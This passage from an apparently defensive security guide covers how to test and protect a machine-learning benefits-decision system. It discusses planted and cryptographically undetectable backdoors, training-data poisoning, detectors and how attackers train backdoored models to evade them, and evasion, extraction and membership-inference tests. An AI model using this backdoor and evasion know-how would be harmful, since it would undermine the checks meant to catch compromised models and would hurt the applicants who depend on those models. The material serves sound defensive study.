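For the benefits company, which trains its own model, this is a small change that removes `torch.load` from the service. If the company uses a downloaded model, it also has to check the other files, because some models come with Python code for an unusual network structure, and running that code is as risky as loading a pickle file. The safetensors library can also have bugs, so it belongs in the component inventory.

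Checking a model's signature before loading it protects against an intruder swapping the weights, which a safe file format doesn't do. The company computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every file in the release and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The service then checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. A hash published next to the download is weaker protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash too.

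A valid signature proves only that the files have not changed since someone with the private key signed them, so a signed model can still be unsafe. If an attacker altered the old decisions before the model was trained on them, the company would unknowingly sign a backdoored model. An older release with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the service should check the version number too.

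### Why a scanner sees only numbers

Suppose the altered decisions taught the model to approve every application that combines a particular occupation and area with an income ending in 37. If a developer had written this rule in Python, a SAST tool or a colleague could find the `if` statement. In the trained model, the rule is spread across many weights that also produce its ordinary decisions. A model-file scanner would find only permitted functions and a long list of numbers. Taint analysis can follow an applicant's data into and out of the model, but it can't identify which decision is wrong.

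DAST would have to find the trigger by chance. The 400 occupations, 1,000 areas and 100 possible endings make 40 million combinations, so a tool that sent 100,000 random applications would have about a 0.25% chance of hitting the right one. Even then, the result would look like an ordinary grant, and the tester would notice the problem only if they knew the application should have been refused.

Elsewhere in its guide, AESIA recommends a more suitable method called STRIP, which changes an input in controlled ways and measures how much the model's answers vary. If the input contains a trigger that survives the changes, the answer tends to stay the same even as the rest of the input changes. STRIP needs an input that contains the trigger, so the company could use it on training records or incoming applications, but not on a model file alone.

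### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not eliminate the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can evade every efficient test, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

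Their example resembles the benefits case. A bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount. The bank tests the model on past cases and finds it accurate.

The first construction works for any model and hides the backdoor from a tester who can only send queries. The altered model checks whether small details in an application make up a valid digital signature for the rest of it, and changes its answer if they do. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of everyday computing already does. A tester who has the weights might still find the part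 of the model that checks signatures.

The second construction also hides the backdoor from a tester who has the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is stronger because someone with the weights can also run every query that a tester without them could. The dishonest firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

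The proof covers two simple kinds of network and needs a different assumption for each. For random Fourier features, finding the backdoor would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is roughly the problem of telling pure noise from noise with a faint wave in a secret direction. For networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units (which keep positive values and turn negative ones into zero), it would require solving sparse PCA, roughly the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Researchers know of no efficient method for either problem, but nobody has proved that none exists.

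The white-box result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in the random Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the ones the key provides, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives the key holder little advantage.

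Bogdanov and colleagues then prove a stronger result for a class of deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely do better than guessing whether the weights contain the backdoor. But the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the key serves a different purpose, which is to change an input considerably while keeping the output almost the same.

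All of these attackers control how the weights are produced. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples. It cites Kaneko's argument that triggers that are too hard to find are also too hard to learn. If that is right, the benefits company is much better off training the model itself, with its own random numbers, than buying a trained one, though it would still have to protect the old decisions.

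A buyer has few defenses against a backdoor. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, further training may not remove the signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The trainer could also prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers from a trustworthy source, but this takes far more computation than the training alone and doesn't protect against a trainer who also chooses the method.

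### How well detectors do in practice

Most attackers probably won't use a construction from a cryptography paper, and detectors find many simpler backdoors. The largest series of tests was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights, and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that forces the model to give a particular answer. It is slower but did better on large models.

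BAIT, the method that won the programme's two rounds on language models, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed malicious sentence tends to complete it once given the first word, whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore tries every word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of the output and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

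*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The scanner prompts the model in 510 different settings to make it repeat this data, and collects fragments that keep recurring. It then tests which fragments make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and give unusually predictable output. A fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

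Khilar subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's, without running the suspect model, and measures which word fragment the difference affects most, compared with the same measurement on a few clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) instead needs only queries. It feeds a model's answers back as new prompts, which may eventually reveal a trigger.

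Some results below are given as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The counts for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Method | Models tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion, Reese and colleagues | Image classifiers | AUC 0.86–0.93 (best per round) | Part of AUC |
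| Trigger inversion, Reese and colleagues | Network-traffic models | AUC 0.71 | Part of AUC |
| BAIT, Reese and colleagues | 125 language models, about half with backdoors | AUC 0.98 | Part of AUC |
| Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters, fixed malicious output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Weight difference, Khilar | Two small language models | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
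| Output-to-input loops | Six language models | Trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |

The results showing no false alarms come from only 13 models, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a persistent problem, partly because clean models learn accidental shortcuts that work like triggers. For instance, an image model may learn to associate cows with grass.

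Detection rates also depend on the backdoor. Four TrojAI detectors with a perfect AUC on language models were tested on 12 more models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing. Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a topic, an obsession with a fictional series, rather than by a phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to that topic. The test used only one of the scanner's settings, but it suggests that the memorised data may not always appear in the output.

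An attacker who knows how the detector works can train a backdoored model to evade it. Khilar trained such models with an extra penalty for whatever the detector measures. The detector then identified none of the triggers, while the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

These figures don't carry over to the benefits model, a small classifier for application data, and Reese and colleagues found that detectors often fail on new kinds of models. Because small models take little compute to train, the company can train a dozen clean copies on records it has checked and compare the delivered model with them. But if those records contain the attack, the copies will contain it too.

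### Accepting a model from someone else

Suppose the company downloads a language model to summarise reports from social services. Before the model reaches any machine that holds applicants' data, the company can take it through five steps:

1. **Provenance.** The company records who trained the model, on which base model and, as far as the publisher discloses it, on which data. It downloads one exact version from the publisher's own account and checks the signature, if there is one. If nobody can say where the weights came from, it looks for another model.
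2. **Format.** It accepts safetensors files and rejects pickle files where there is a choice. A developer reads any Python code that comes with the model.
3. **Scan.** It scans every file, whatever its extension, with an up-to-date scanner that uses a permitted list. An error or an unreadable archive counts as a failure.
4. **Isolated loading.** It loads the model in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or real data, and records file changes and new processes. Anything unexpected is a reason to reject the model, but an uneventful run proves little, since some malicious files can recognise a virtual machine. If the model exists only as a pickle file, this is where the company converts it to safetensors.
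5. **Behavioural tests.** It runs a backdoor scanner suited to language models, then compares the model's summaries of invented reports with those of a model from an unrelated publisher. A backdoor may survive all of this, so the model gets no access to the grant decision, and the official still sees the original report.

The company then signs the exact files it tested, and the service refuses to load any others.

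## Testing the running system (DAST and fuzzing)

Some flaws appear only when code, libraries, settings and user accounts work together, so the company also has to run the benefits system and attack it. DAST does this from outside, through the same addresses that applicants and clerks use, and needs no source code. Fuzzing usually targets a single program or library, runs it on very many generated inputs and often monitors it from inside.

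### A scan step by step

The company scans a test copy of the system, built from the containers it delivers and filled with invented cases. On a live system, the scan's hostile requests could create real grants or lock clerks out of their accounts.

The scanner first maps the endpoints, the addresses where the service accepts requests. It can crawl the site by following links and filling in forms, or read an interface description, a file that lists endpoints and their parameters. The description often includes endpoints that no page links to, but it may leave out ones that the developers forgot to document, so it is best to use both methods.

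Next, the scanner logs in under each role. For the benefits system, it needs accounts for at least an applicant, a clerk in each of two towns and an administrator, and it also has to test the system without logging in. The scanner must detect when the service logs it out, or it may test only the login page for the rest of the overnight scan.

For each endpoint and role, the scanner sends a valid request and records the normal response. It then changes one part of the request at a time, for example by leaving out a field, entering very long text, or replacing the case number with another applicant's.

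The scanner then checks the response or a side effect for signs of a flaw. For example, to test the PDF fallback that put the applicant's filename into a shell command, the scanner can upload a harmless report under a name that would make a shell wait ten seconds. If the response normally takes one second and now takes eleven, the shell probably ran part of the filename.

The server may have been busy, so the scanner replays the request to confirm the result. If one ordinary request in 20 is that slow, and slow requests are independent, three slow responses in a row would occur by chance about once in 8,000 attempts. But slow requests cluster when a server is busy, so the scanner should vary the delay and send harmless requests in between. The company can save the confirmed request and replay it on every later build to check that the flaw has not returned.

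### How the scanner knows that something went wrong

A test needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a result is wrong. For many inputs, nobody has such a rule, which is known as the oracle problem. A crash or a database error is easy to recognise, but a page that looks normal may wrongly show a clerk a case from another town.

Scanners get around this in several ways. To find places where an attacker could insert a script, they submit a distinctive piece of text and check whether it comes back in a form a browser would run. For flaws with no visible effect, they try to make the server contact a machine the tester controls. To test permissions, they repeat an administrator's request as an applicant and compare the responses. This method requires a list of what each role may see, because identical responses are fine if the page is public.

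A strict oracle reduces false alarms. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, command injection counts as confirmed only if an unintended command runs, and path traversal only if the program accesses a file outside the permitted folder. An error message is enough only if the error is itself the weakness. But a strict oracle misses real flaws whose effects the tester can't observe.

### Three tests for the benefits system

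The benefits company could start with one test for each of the three concerns that AESIA names for DAST:

| Concern | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Without logging in, request a prediction from the model's internal endpoint, then request the model file | The service refuses both requests, returns no score and logs the attempts |
| Control of input data | As an applicant, submit a valid form with an extra field that has the same name as the income figure from the tax authority | The service rejects the form or ignores the field, and the stored case keeps the tax authority's figure |
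| Escalation of privileges | As a clerk with read-only access, send the request that an administrator uses to correct a household's data | The service refuses, and the record is unchanged when an administrator opens it |

The last two tests check the stored data because a service can return an error after it has saved the change. An off-the-shelf scanner has no rules for which income figure should count or what a read-only clerk may do, so the company has to write these tests itself.

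In AESIA's example of a workplace attendance system, the provider runs DAST periodically in production. For the benefits system, most scanning should run on the test copy, but the containers don't include each authority's network settings or user accounts. The company should therefore repeat these three tests after each installation, using an invented household.

### Langflow's open endpoint

Langflow is an open-source platform for building AI agents and workflows visually. *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability* explains that before version 1.3.0, the platform's endpoint for validating code also ran the code, without requiring a login. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore take it over.

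MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) credits the discovery to Naveen Sunkavally of the security firm Horizon3.ai. It gives a severity of 9.8 and classifies the weakness as CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025, four weeks after the CVE entry was published.

An ordinary scan could plausibly have found the missing login check, because it only has to send each request without a session and see which ones work. But the endpoint has to be on the scanner's list, and a crawler that only follows links might never find it. The scan would have been less likely to show that the endpoint ran code, because the scanner would have to detect that the field takes Python and send a harmless program with an observable effect.

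The missing login is reason enough to investigate. The benefits company can keep a short list of endpoints that are meant to be public and block any build in which another endpoint works without a login. Developers of an endpoint like Langflow's should also make it check code without running it, because otherwise any user with an account could still take over the server.

### How small flaws added up in Triton

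NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server runs models from many frameworks and answers requests for predictions. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security firm Wiz, describes how an attacker without a login could combine several flaws to take over the server.

The attack began with a very large request, which caused an error. The error message contained the name of a private block of memory that parts of the server used to exchange data. Triton also let users name a block of shared memory for their own inputs and outputs, but it didn't check whether the block belonged to the user. An attacker could therefore enter the private name from the error message, then use ordinary requests to read and change the server's internal data and potentially gain full control of the server.

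A scan would plausibly find the leak, since scanners commonly send oversized requests and search error messages for internal names, but it would probably rate the leak as minor. The missing ownership check is much harder to find this way. A scanner would have to copy a name from an error message into a different kind of request, then detect that the server should have refused it. This is the oracle problem again, because the server accepted the name without reporting an error. Turning this access into a takeover requires detailed knowledge of the server's memory, so an ordinary scan would not achieve it.

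These types of flaw have simple fixes. Error messages to users should contain only a reference number, with the details kept in an internal log. The server should also check who owns a memory block before using it. Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix in version 25.07 on 4 August. During those 81 days, component analysis had no published vulnerability entry to match against. A company that fixed even minor leaks of internal names in its own code would have a better chance of stopping a similar chain early.

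### Fuzzing the code beneath the model

MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) describes the main Triton flaw as an out-of-bounds write, a broader term that includes buffer overflows. Python normally raises an error if a program reads past the end of a list, but a C++ program may read or overwrite whatever comes next in memory and keep running. Much of the code under PyTorch is written in C++ or for GPUs, so fuzzing suits these libraries better than it suits the company's own Python.

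A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, such as small PDFs. It changes some bytes, runs the program and records which branches of the code the program executes. If a changed file reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Most random files fail the program's first check, but one that passes becomes the basis for thousands more. The fuzzer can therefore reach code deeper in the program without a description of the file format.

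A memory sanitiser solves part of the oracle problem by checking memory accesses while the program runs and reporting invalid ones. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, give a GPU function that adds two lists of `n` numbers:

```
if (idx <= n) {
    c[idx] = a[idx] + b[idx];
}
```

Positions run from 0 to `n - 1`, so the condition should be `idx < n`. The faulty version writes one number too many, an error too small to crash the GPU. NVIDIA's own sanitiser catches it, but Google's AddressSanitizer doesn't because it checks only memory used by the main processor (CPU).

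Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis ran their fuzzer, cuFuzz, on 14 programs written for NVIDIA GPUs. It found 43 previously unknown bugs, including 19 in NVIDIA's commercial libraries, and developers had fixed 40 of them by publication. Only four appeared as crashes, and detecting the other 39 required a sanitiser. Three of the 43 bugs were in cuDNN, a neural network library that PyTorch uses. Both researchers work for NVIDIA, which gives little reason to doubt the count because they were reporting bugs in their employer's products.

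Fuzzing whole programs with cuFuzz worked much better than fuzzing one GPU function at a time. On nine open-source programs, function-level fuzzing found six of 14 GPU bugs and raised 16 false alarms, many of them from inputs that the rest of the program would have rejected. cuFuzz found all 14, plus ten bugs in CPU code, with no false alarms. However, recording which GPU code ran cut the number of tests per second by 67%, and the memory check alone cut it by 39%.

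*CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and Han, 2026), a different tool despite its name, avoids some of these problems by converting GPU programs into CPU programs, so that existing sanitisers work on them. The paper reports 122 vulnerabilities in widely used benchmark programs. CuFuzz converts programs as they are compiled, so it probably can't test libraries whose source code NVIDIA doesn't publish.

PyTorch itself is harder to fuzz because its functions expect tensors (grids of numbers with a data type and a shape), and random bytes rarely form a valid tensor. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to write a harness for each function, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into valid arguments. In one harness, the first byte selects one of 12 data types, the second sets the number of dimensions,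 and later bytes give the size of each dimension and the values. Fuzzing 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions for eight hours each revealed 42 new bugs, eight of which developers had fixed by the time the paper appeared.

A small, valid input can disable a service, as a bug in a PyTorch function shows. The function lists all combinations of a given length. Eleven numbers in groups of ten, with repeats allowed, have 184,756 combinations, but the function was written to build all 11¹⁰ ordered selections, about 26 billion, and then discard the surplus. Its memory use grew out of control and it hung. If a service let users choose the group length, one request could stop it.

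Qin and colleagues used differences between CPU and GPU results as an oracle where nothing crashed, and 14 of the 42 bugs were such differences. To allow for rounding, they ignored differences within tolerances of 1% relative and 0.001 absolute. PyTorch's developers rejected four reports, either because the function worked as documented or because they considered the difference acceptable. Even a tiny difference can matter in the benefits system. Scores of 0.4997 on one town's CPU and 0.5003 on another's GPU would pass the comparison, but with a threshold of 0.5, one household would be refused a grant and the other would get one.

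Comparing the two processors cannot reveal a mistake that both make. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) therefore looks for functions similar in purpose to those in old bug reports and tests each one against an oracle written for what it is supposed to do. This can find wrong results that cause no crash, but the oracle may be wrong, so someone has to verify each reported bug.

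Qin and colleagues' campaign fuzzed 1,813 functions for eight hours each, or about 14,500 hours in total. Fuzzing on that scale is a job for the libraries' developers rather than a small company. The benefits company should instead fuzz its PDF reader, the part that strangers can reach, and use a sanitiser if the reader contains C or C++ code.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge to test how well AI can automate this work. The final, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software written in C and Java, including the PDF library PDFBox. Organisers planted most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not recall the answers.

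*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. Tasks covered either a whole project or only a recent change to the code. A system proved a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. Patches earned more points than proofs, fast answers earned more than slow ones, and inaccurate submissions lowered the score.

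Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, though Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report, or a bundle linking these, so it is not the cost of finding a flaw. Total spending was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws DARPA counted. That figure is too high for a single system, because the seven teams often paid to find the same flaws.

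Not all the findings required AI. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same software for up to six hours, specifying which harnesses could reach a flaw. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of 40 in C but only four of 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, mostly because their language models could work out how to build a valid compressed file or satisfy a complicated text pattern. Fifteen of these 22 were in tasks that identified a recent code change. A company can give an AI tool the same help by running it on each change.

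Some failures had ordinary causes. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems rejected valid proofs if they replayed each input only once. Detecting another flaw, an integer overflow, required a different sanitiser, which only one team used. In PDFBox, an easily triggered flaw kept stopping the program before the fuzzers could reach two others. A company that fuzzes its PDF reader should therefore fix the flaws it finds and then run the fuzzer again.

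Reliability mattered more than sophistication. Two strong competitors stopped working partway through, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that reliably applying basic techniques would have been enough to finish in the top three.

The patches also need human review. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools the planted flaws, along with proofs of them. Reviewers read every patch that passed the automatic tests and rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. For example, some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting its cause.

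The competition used models from 2025 or earlier, so its results probably understate what such systems can do now. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Python code that passes static checks

The competition didn't cover Python, the language of the benefits service. The study *Beyond Static Guarantees* examined how much Python code that passes static checks can still be exploited when it runs. It used 1,355 files from three collections of security examples. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 701 of the files and found nothing in the other 654.

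An LLM agent read the 654 clean files five times each and kept a suspected weakness only if at least three readings agreed. This left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. A second agent, running on the same model, wrote attacks and tried them in containers with no network connection, again five times. It confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the clean files. With partly successful attacks included, the total is 95 files, or 14.5%.

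The confirmed weaknesses included six cases of missing permission checks (CWE-862), a type that neither scanner reported anywhere in the collection. They also included seven cases of path traversal, although Bandit has rules for it.

The 12.7% is not a good estimate for ordinary software because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky code. In the only hand-curated collection, the agent confirmed two of 37 suspicions. The same model suggested and confirmed the weaknesses, so it could repeat its own mistakes, and no human expert checked its verdicts. Twenty-nine confirmations concerned predictable random numbers, where a test may show only that the code uses an unsuitable generator, not that an attacker gains anything.

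Other limits make the figure too low. The agents never attacked the 419 files in which the LLM suspected nothing, and the containers lacked services that some attacks need. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap but weak evidence of its size. The whole process took about 29 hours, compared with 77 seconds for the static scan, so a company would want to save such attacks for code that handles uploads, permissions or stored objects.

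### What DAST misses

A scanner can't test pages it doesn't reach. In the benefits system, the appeal form might appear only after a refusal, so the scanner would have to submit a complete application that the model rejects. Scanners also distribute their requests unevenly. *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (2025) reports that an earlier scanner, Black Widow, concentrated heavily on the login section and may have tested an application's main functions less as a result.

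The company can add invented cases at every stage to the test copy, so that the scanner can reach an appeal form. The company can also measure how much of the server's code runs during a scan. *SpiderSapien* (2026) uses this measure, along with the number of flaws found, to compare scanners on nine web applications. Even if a scanner reports no flaws, code that did not run is untested, and code that ran may still contain flaws that the scanner's inputs did not trigger.

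Logic errors are harder to detect because every request can be valid. Suppose a household applies for a grant in two towns on the same day and both pay. Each town's service has followed its own rules, so a scanner will not flag the second payment unless somebody has written a test for duplicate grants. AI tools are getting better at finding such errors, according to researchers quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, but they still need information about the rules.

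A wrong decision by the model, such as a grant triggered by a backdoor, looks like any other response. It causes no memory error, and a CPU and a GPU give the same result because both calculate correctly with the same altered weights. To detect the mistake, a test needs the correct decision for that household, or at least a rule that the decision must obey.

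## Automated security tests of the model's behaviour

For each test household, a security regression suite stores the correct decision, an attack meant to change that decision, and a limit on how often the attack may succeed. The company runs the suite after every change to the model, the training data or the prompt. In AESIA's benefits example, the red team builds such tests and must add new attacks as they become known.

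One entry for the benefits system could look like this:

```
name:       evasion-014
input:      invented household 014, which the rules exclude from aid
attack:     try every permitted occupation and education level
expected:   refusal each time
limit:      0 grants
run after:  any change to the model, training data or libraries
```

The test uses an invented household so that the right answer comes from the aid programme's rules rather than from an old decision that may have been wrong. Because a model that refused everybody would pass every test like this one, the suite also needs households that must receive aid. OWASP's *AI security testing* calls this positive testing.

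OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is a useful checklist for choosing tests. According to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 came out in November 2025 and covers the application, model, data and infrastructure. The guide has 32 tests, including evasion (AITG-MOD-01), poisoned training sets (MOD-03), membership inference (MOD-04), prompt injection (APP-01 and APP-02) and model extraction (APP-09). OWASP still classes it as an incubator project, so the company should record which version it used.

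### What an applicant can change

An evasion test looks for the input that does the most damage within a permitted change:

worst-case loss = max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ in Δ(x)

Here x is the application, y the correct decision and f the model. The loss L grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The change is δ, and Δ(x) is the set of changes that the tester permits for this application. An ordinary accuracy test covers only δ = 0.

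Tests on images usually define Δ(x) by distance, for example by letting each pixel change only slightly so that the picture looks the same. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) explains that such distances work less well for tables. In the benefits system, they would allow impossible changes and exclude easy ones. Suppose the test scales income (€0 to €50,000) and occupation (numbered 1 to 400) to between 0 and 1, and lets each change by up to 0.01. It could then lower the tax authority's income figure by €500, which no applicant can do, or set the occupation to 14.7, which does not exist. But it could not switch from occupation 12 to occupation 388, which an applicant can do with one click in a menu.

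It makes more sense to define the permitted changes field by field:

| Field | Source of the value | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Tax authority | None |
| Property | Land registry | None |
| Area | Applicant, checked against the register of residents | None |
| Occupation | Applicant | Any of 400 listed occupations |
| Education | Applicant | Any of eight levels that fits the occupation |
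| Rent and debts | Applicant | Any amounts that fit the other figures |
| Uploaded PDF | Applicant | New wording with the same facts |

These limits depend on what each authority checks. If one town does not retrieve tax records, its applicants can alter their reported income too, and the company needs a separate set of tests for that town.

Occupation and education have at most 3,200 combinations, so the company can try them all and find the exact worst case for those two fields. Testing 1,000 invented households this way takes at most 3.2 million predictions, which should be manageable for a small model.

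Rent and debts can take too many values to list. The usual method for such fields is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, describe as the basis of the strongest current attacks. It repeats one step:

new x = Π(x + α · sign(∇L(f(x), y)))

The gradient ∇L shows whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every changeable number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then replaces any forbidden value with the nearest permitted one. After perhaps 50 steps from each of several starting points, the tester keeps the worst result. PGD may miss the true worst case, so a failed search does not prove that the model is safe.

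Ben-Tov and colleagues adapted PGD to tabular data. Their system analyses the data to extract rules about which values cannot occur together, such as an age of 19 and pensioner status. It then changes only a few fields and corrects the result to fit the rules. In one of their tests, attacks that obeyed a set of extracted rules still succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60% in earlier work.

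Unrealistic attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) gives one model, built with the decision-tree library CatBoost, a robustness score of 83 under attacks without realistic limits, but 65 under attacks designed for tables. The vast majority of the inputs from the attacks without realistic limits were invalid. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, which gives invalid inputs less weight, as it should, because an impossible application should count for little.

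Tree models have no useful gradient, so testing them requires attacks other than PGD. *FraudBench* (2026) therefore includes tree models in its tests of fraud and credit-risk models, where they are common. If the benefits company replaced its neural network with a tree model, it would also have to change its evasion tests.

Some attacks succeed because the applicant lies in a way that no model could detect. If the aid rules take occupation into account, an applicant who invents an occupation may get a decision that would be correct if the form were true. Retraining will not fix this, but checking employment records might. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks leave out borrowers' incentives and lenders' verification. If merely rewording the PDF changes a decision, however, the fault is in the model. The company should therefore note for each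 successful attack whether a document check would have stopped it.

The main metric is the share of ineligible households for which at least one permitted change produces a grant. Average loss is less useful because it can fall even as more ineligible households receive a grant.

### Poisoning the training data on purpose

A poisoning test attacks the training process. The tester takes a copy of the training data and alters, say, 100 of 100,000 past decisions so that people in one occupation always receive aid. The company then runs its normal data checks and trains a model on the data that passes them.

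The test measures the share of altered records that the checks caught, the share of ineligible households in that occupation that now receive aid, and the change in accuracy on clean cases. If the new model gives aid to 90% of those households, while a model trained on clean data gives it to 5%, the attack has worked, even if overall accuracy has barely changed. Repeating the test with 10, 50 and 500 altered records shows roughly how many an attacker would need.

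This measures the company's defences, but it can't show whether somebody has already poisoned the real data. To check for that, OWASP recommends running the model on a test set of known inputs and correct outputs. Such a set can reveal poisoning that affects ordinary decisions, but it will miss a backdoor if no test case contains the trigger. AESIA suggests RONI ("reject on negative impact"), which discards training records that reduce accuracy, but this method has the same limitation.

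The test requires retraining, so it makes sense to run it when the data or the data checks change and to skip it when a developer only edits a prompt.

### How good a copy an attacker can make

In an extraction test, the tester sends the model a fixed number of queries, trains a copy on the answers and measures how often the copy and the model agree on new applications. The overall agreement rate can be misleading because, if the model refuses 80% of applications, a copy that refuses all of them agrees with it 80% of the time. The tester should report agreement separately for grants and refusals, and repeat the test with different numbers of queries, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

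The tester should also try using the copy for a transfer attack, in which an attacker searches for adversarial examples on a similar model and then tries them on the real one. OWASP gives the hypothetical example of a system that estimates a horse's age from a photo. A direct search finds no harmful input, so the tester trains a substitute on a database of horse photos. Some inputs that fool the substitute also fool the real system, and one of them would cause unacceptable harm. A limit on queries would not have prevented this, because the tester trained the substitute without querying the real system.

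An applicant to the benefits system sees one decision per application, so 10,000 queries would be hard to hide. Someone using a clerk's account could send far more and might also see the model's score. AESIA recommends limiting queries from each source and rounding the output or adding noise to it. The company can run the extraction test with and without these measures to measure how much they help. They don't protect against an insider who copies the model file.

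### Membership inference and the few people it exposes

To test for membership inference, the company needs records that it used in training and comparable records that it did not, so it must set aside some of the old decisions before training. The attack gives each record a score and flags those above a threshold as members of the training set. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags.

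In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Only the first attack can reliably reveal whether a particular person's data was used in training.

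An attack can also be useless despite decent average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple attack on an image model, treating a low loss as a sign that an example was in the training set. The attack was right about 60% of the time, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members of the training set.

They also developed a stronger attack, LiRA, which trains many "shadow models" similar to the target, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which group the target's answer resembles more. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) retested it with 256 shadow models. One of their datasets, Purchase-100, is a table of nearly 200,000 purchase records, so it is closer to the benefits data than the image collections common in this research. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack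 identified 4.5% of members. With stronger measures against overfitting, this fell to 0.8%, while the model's test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%.

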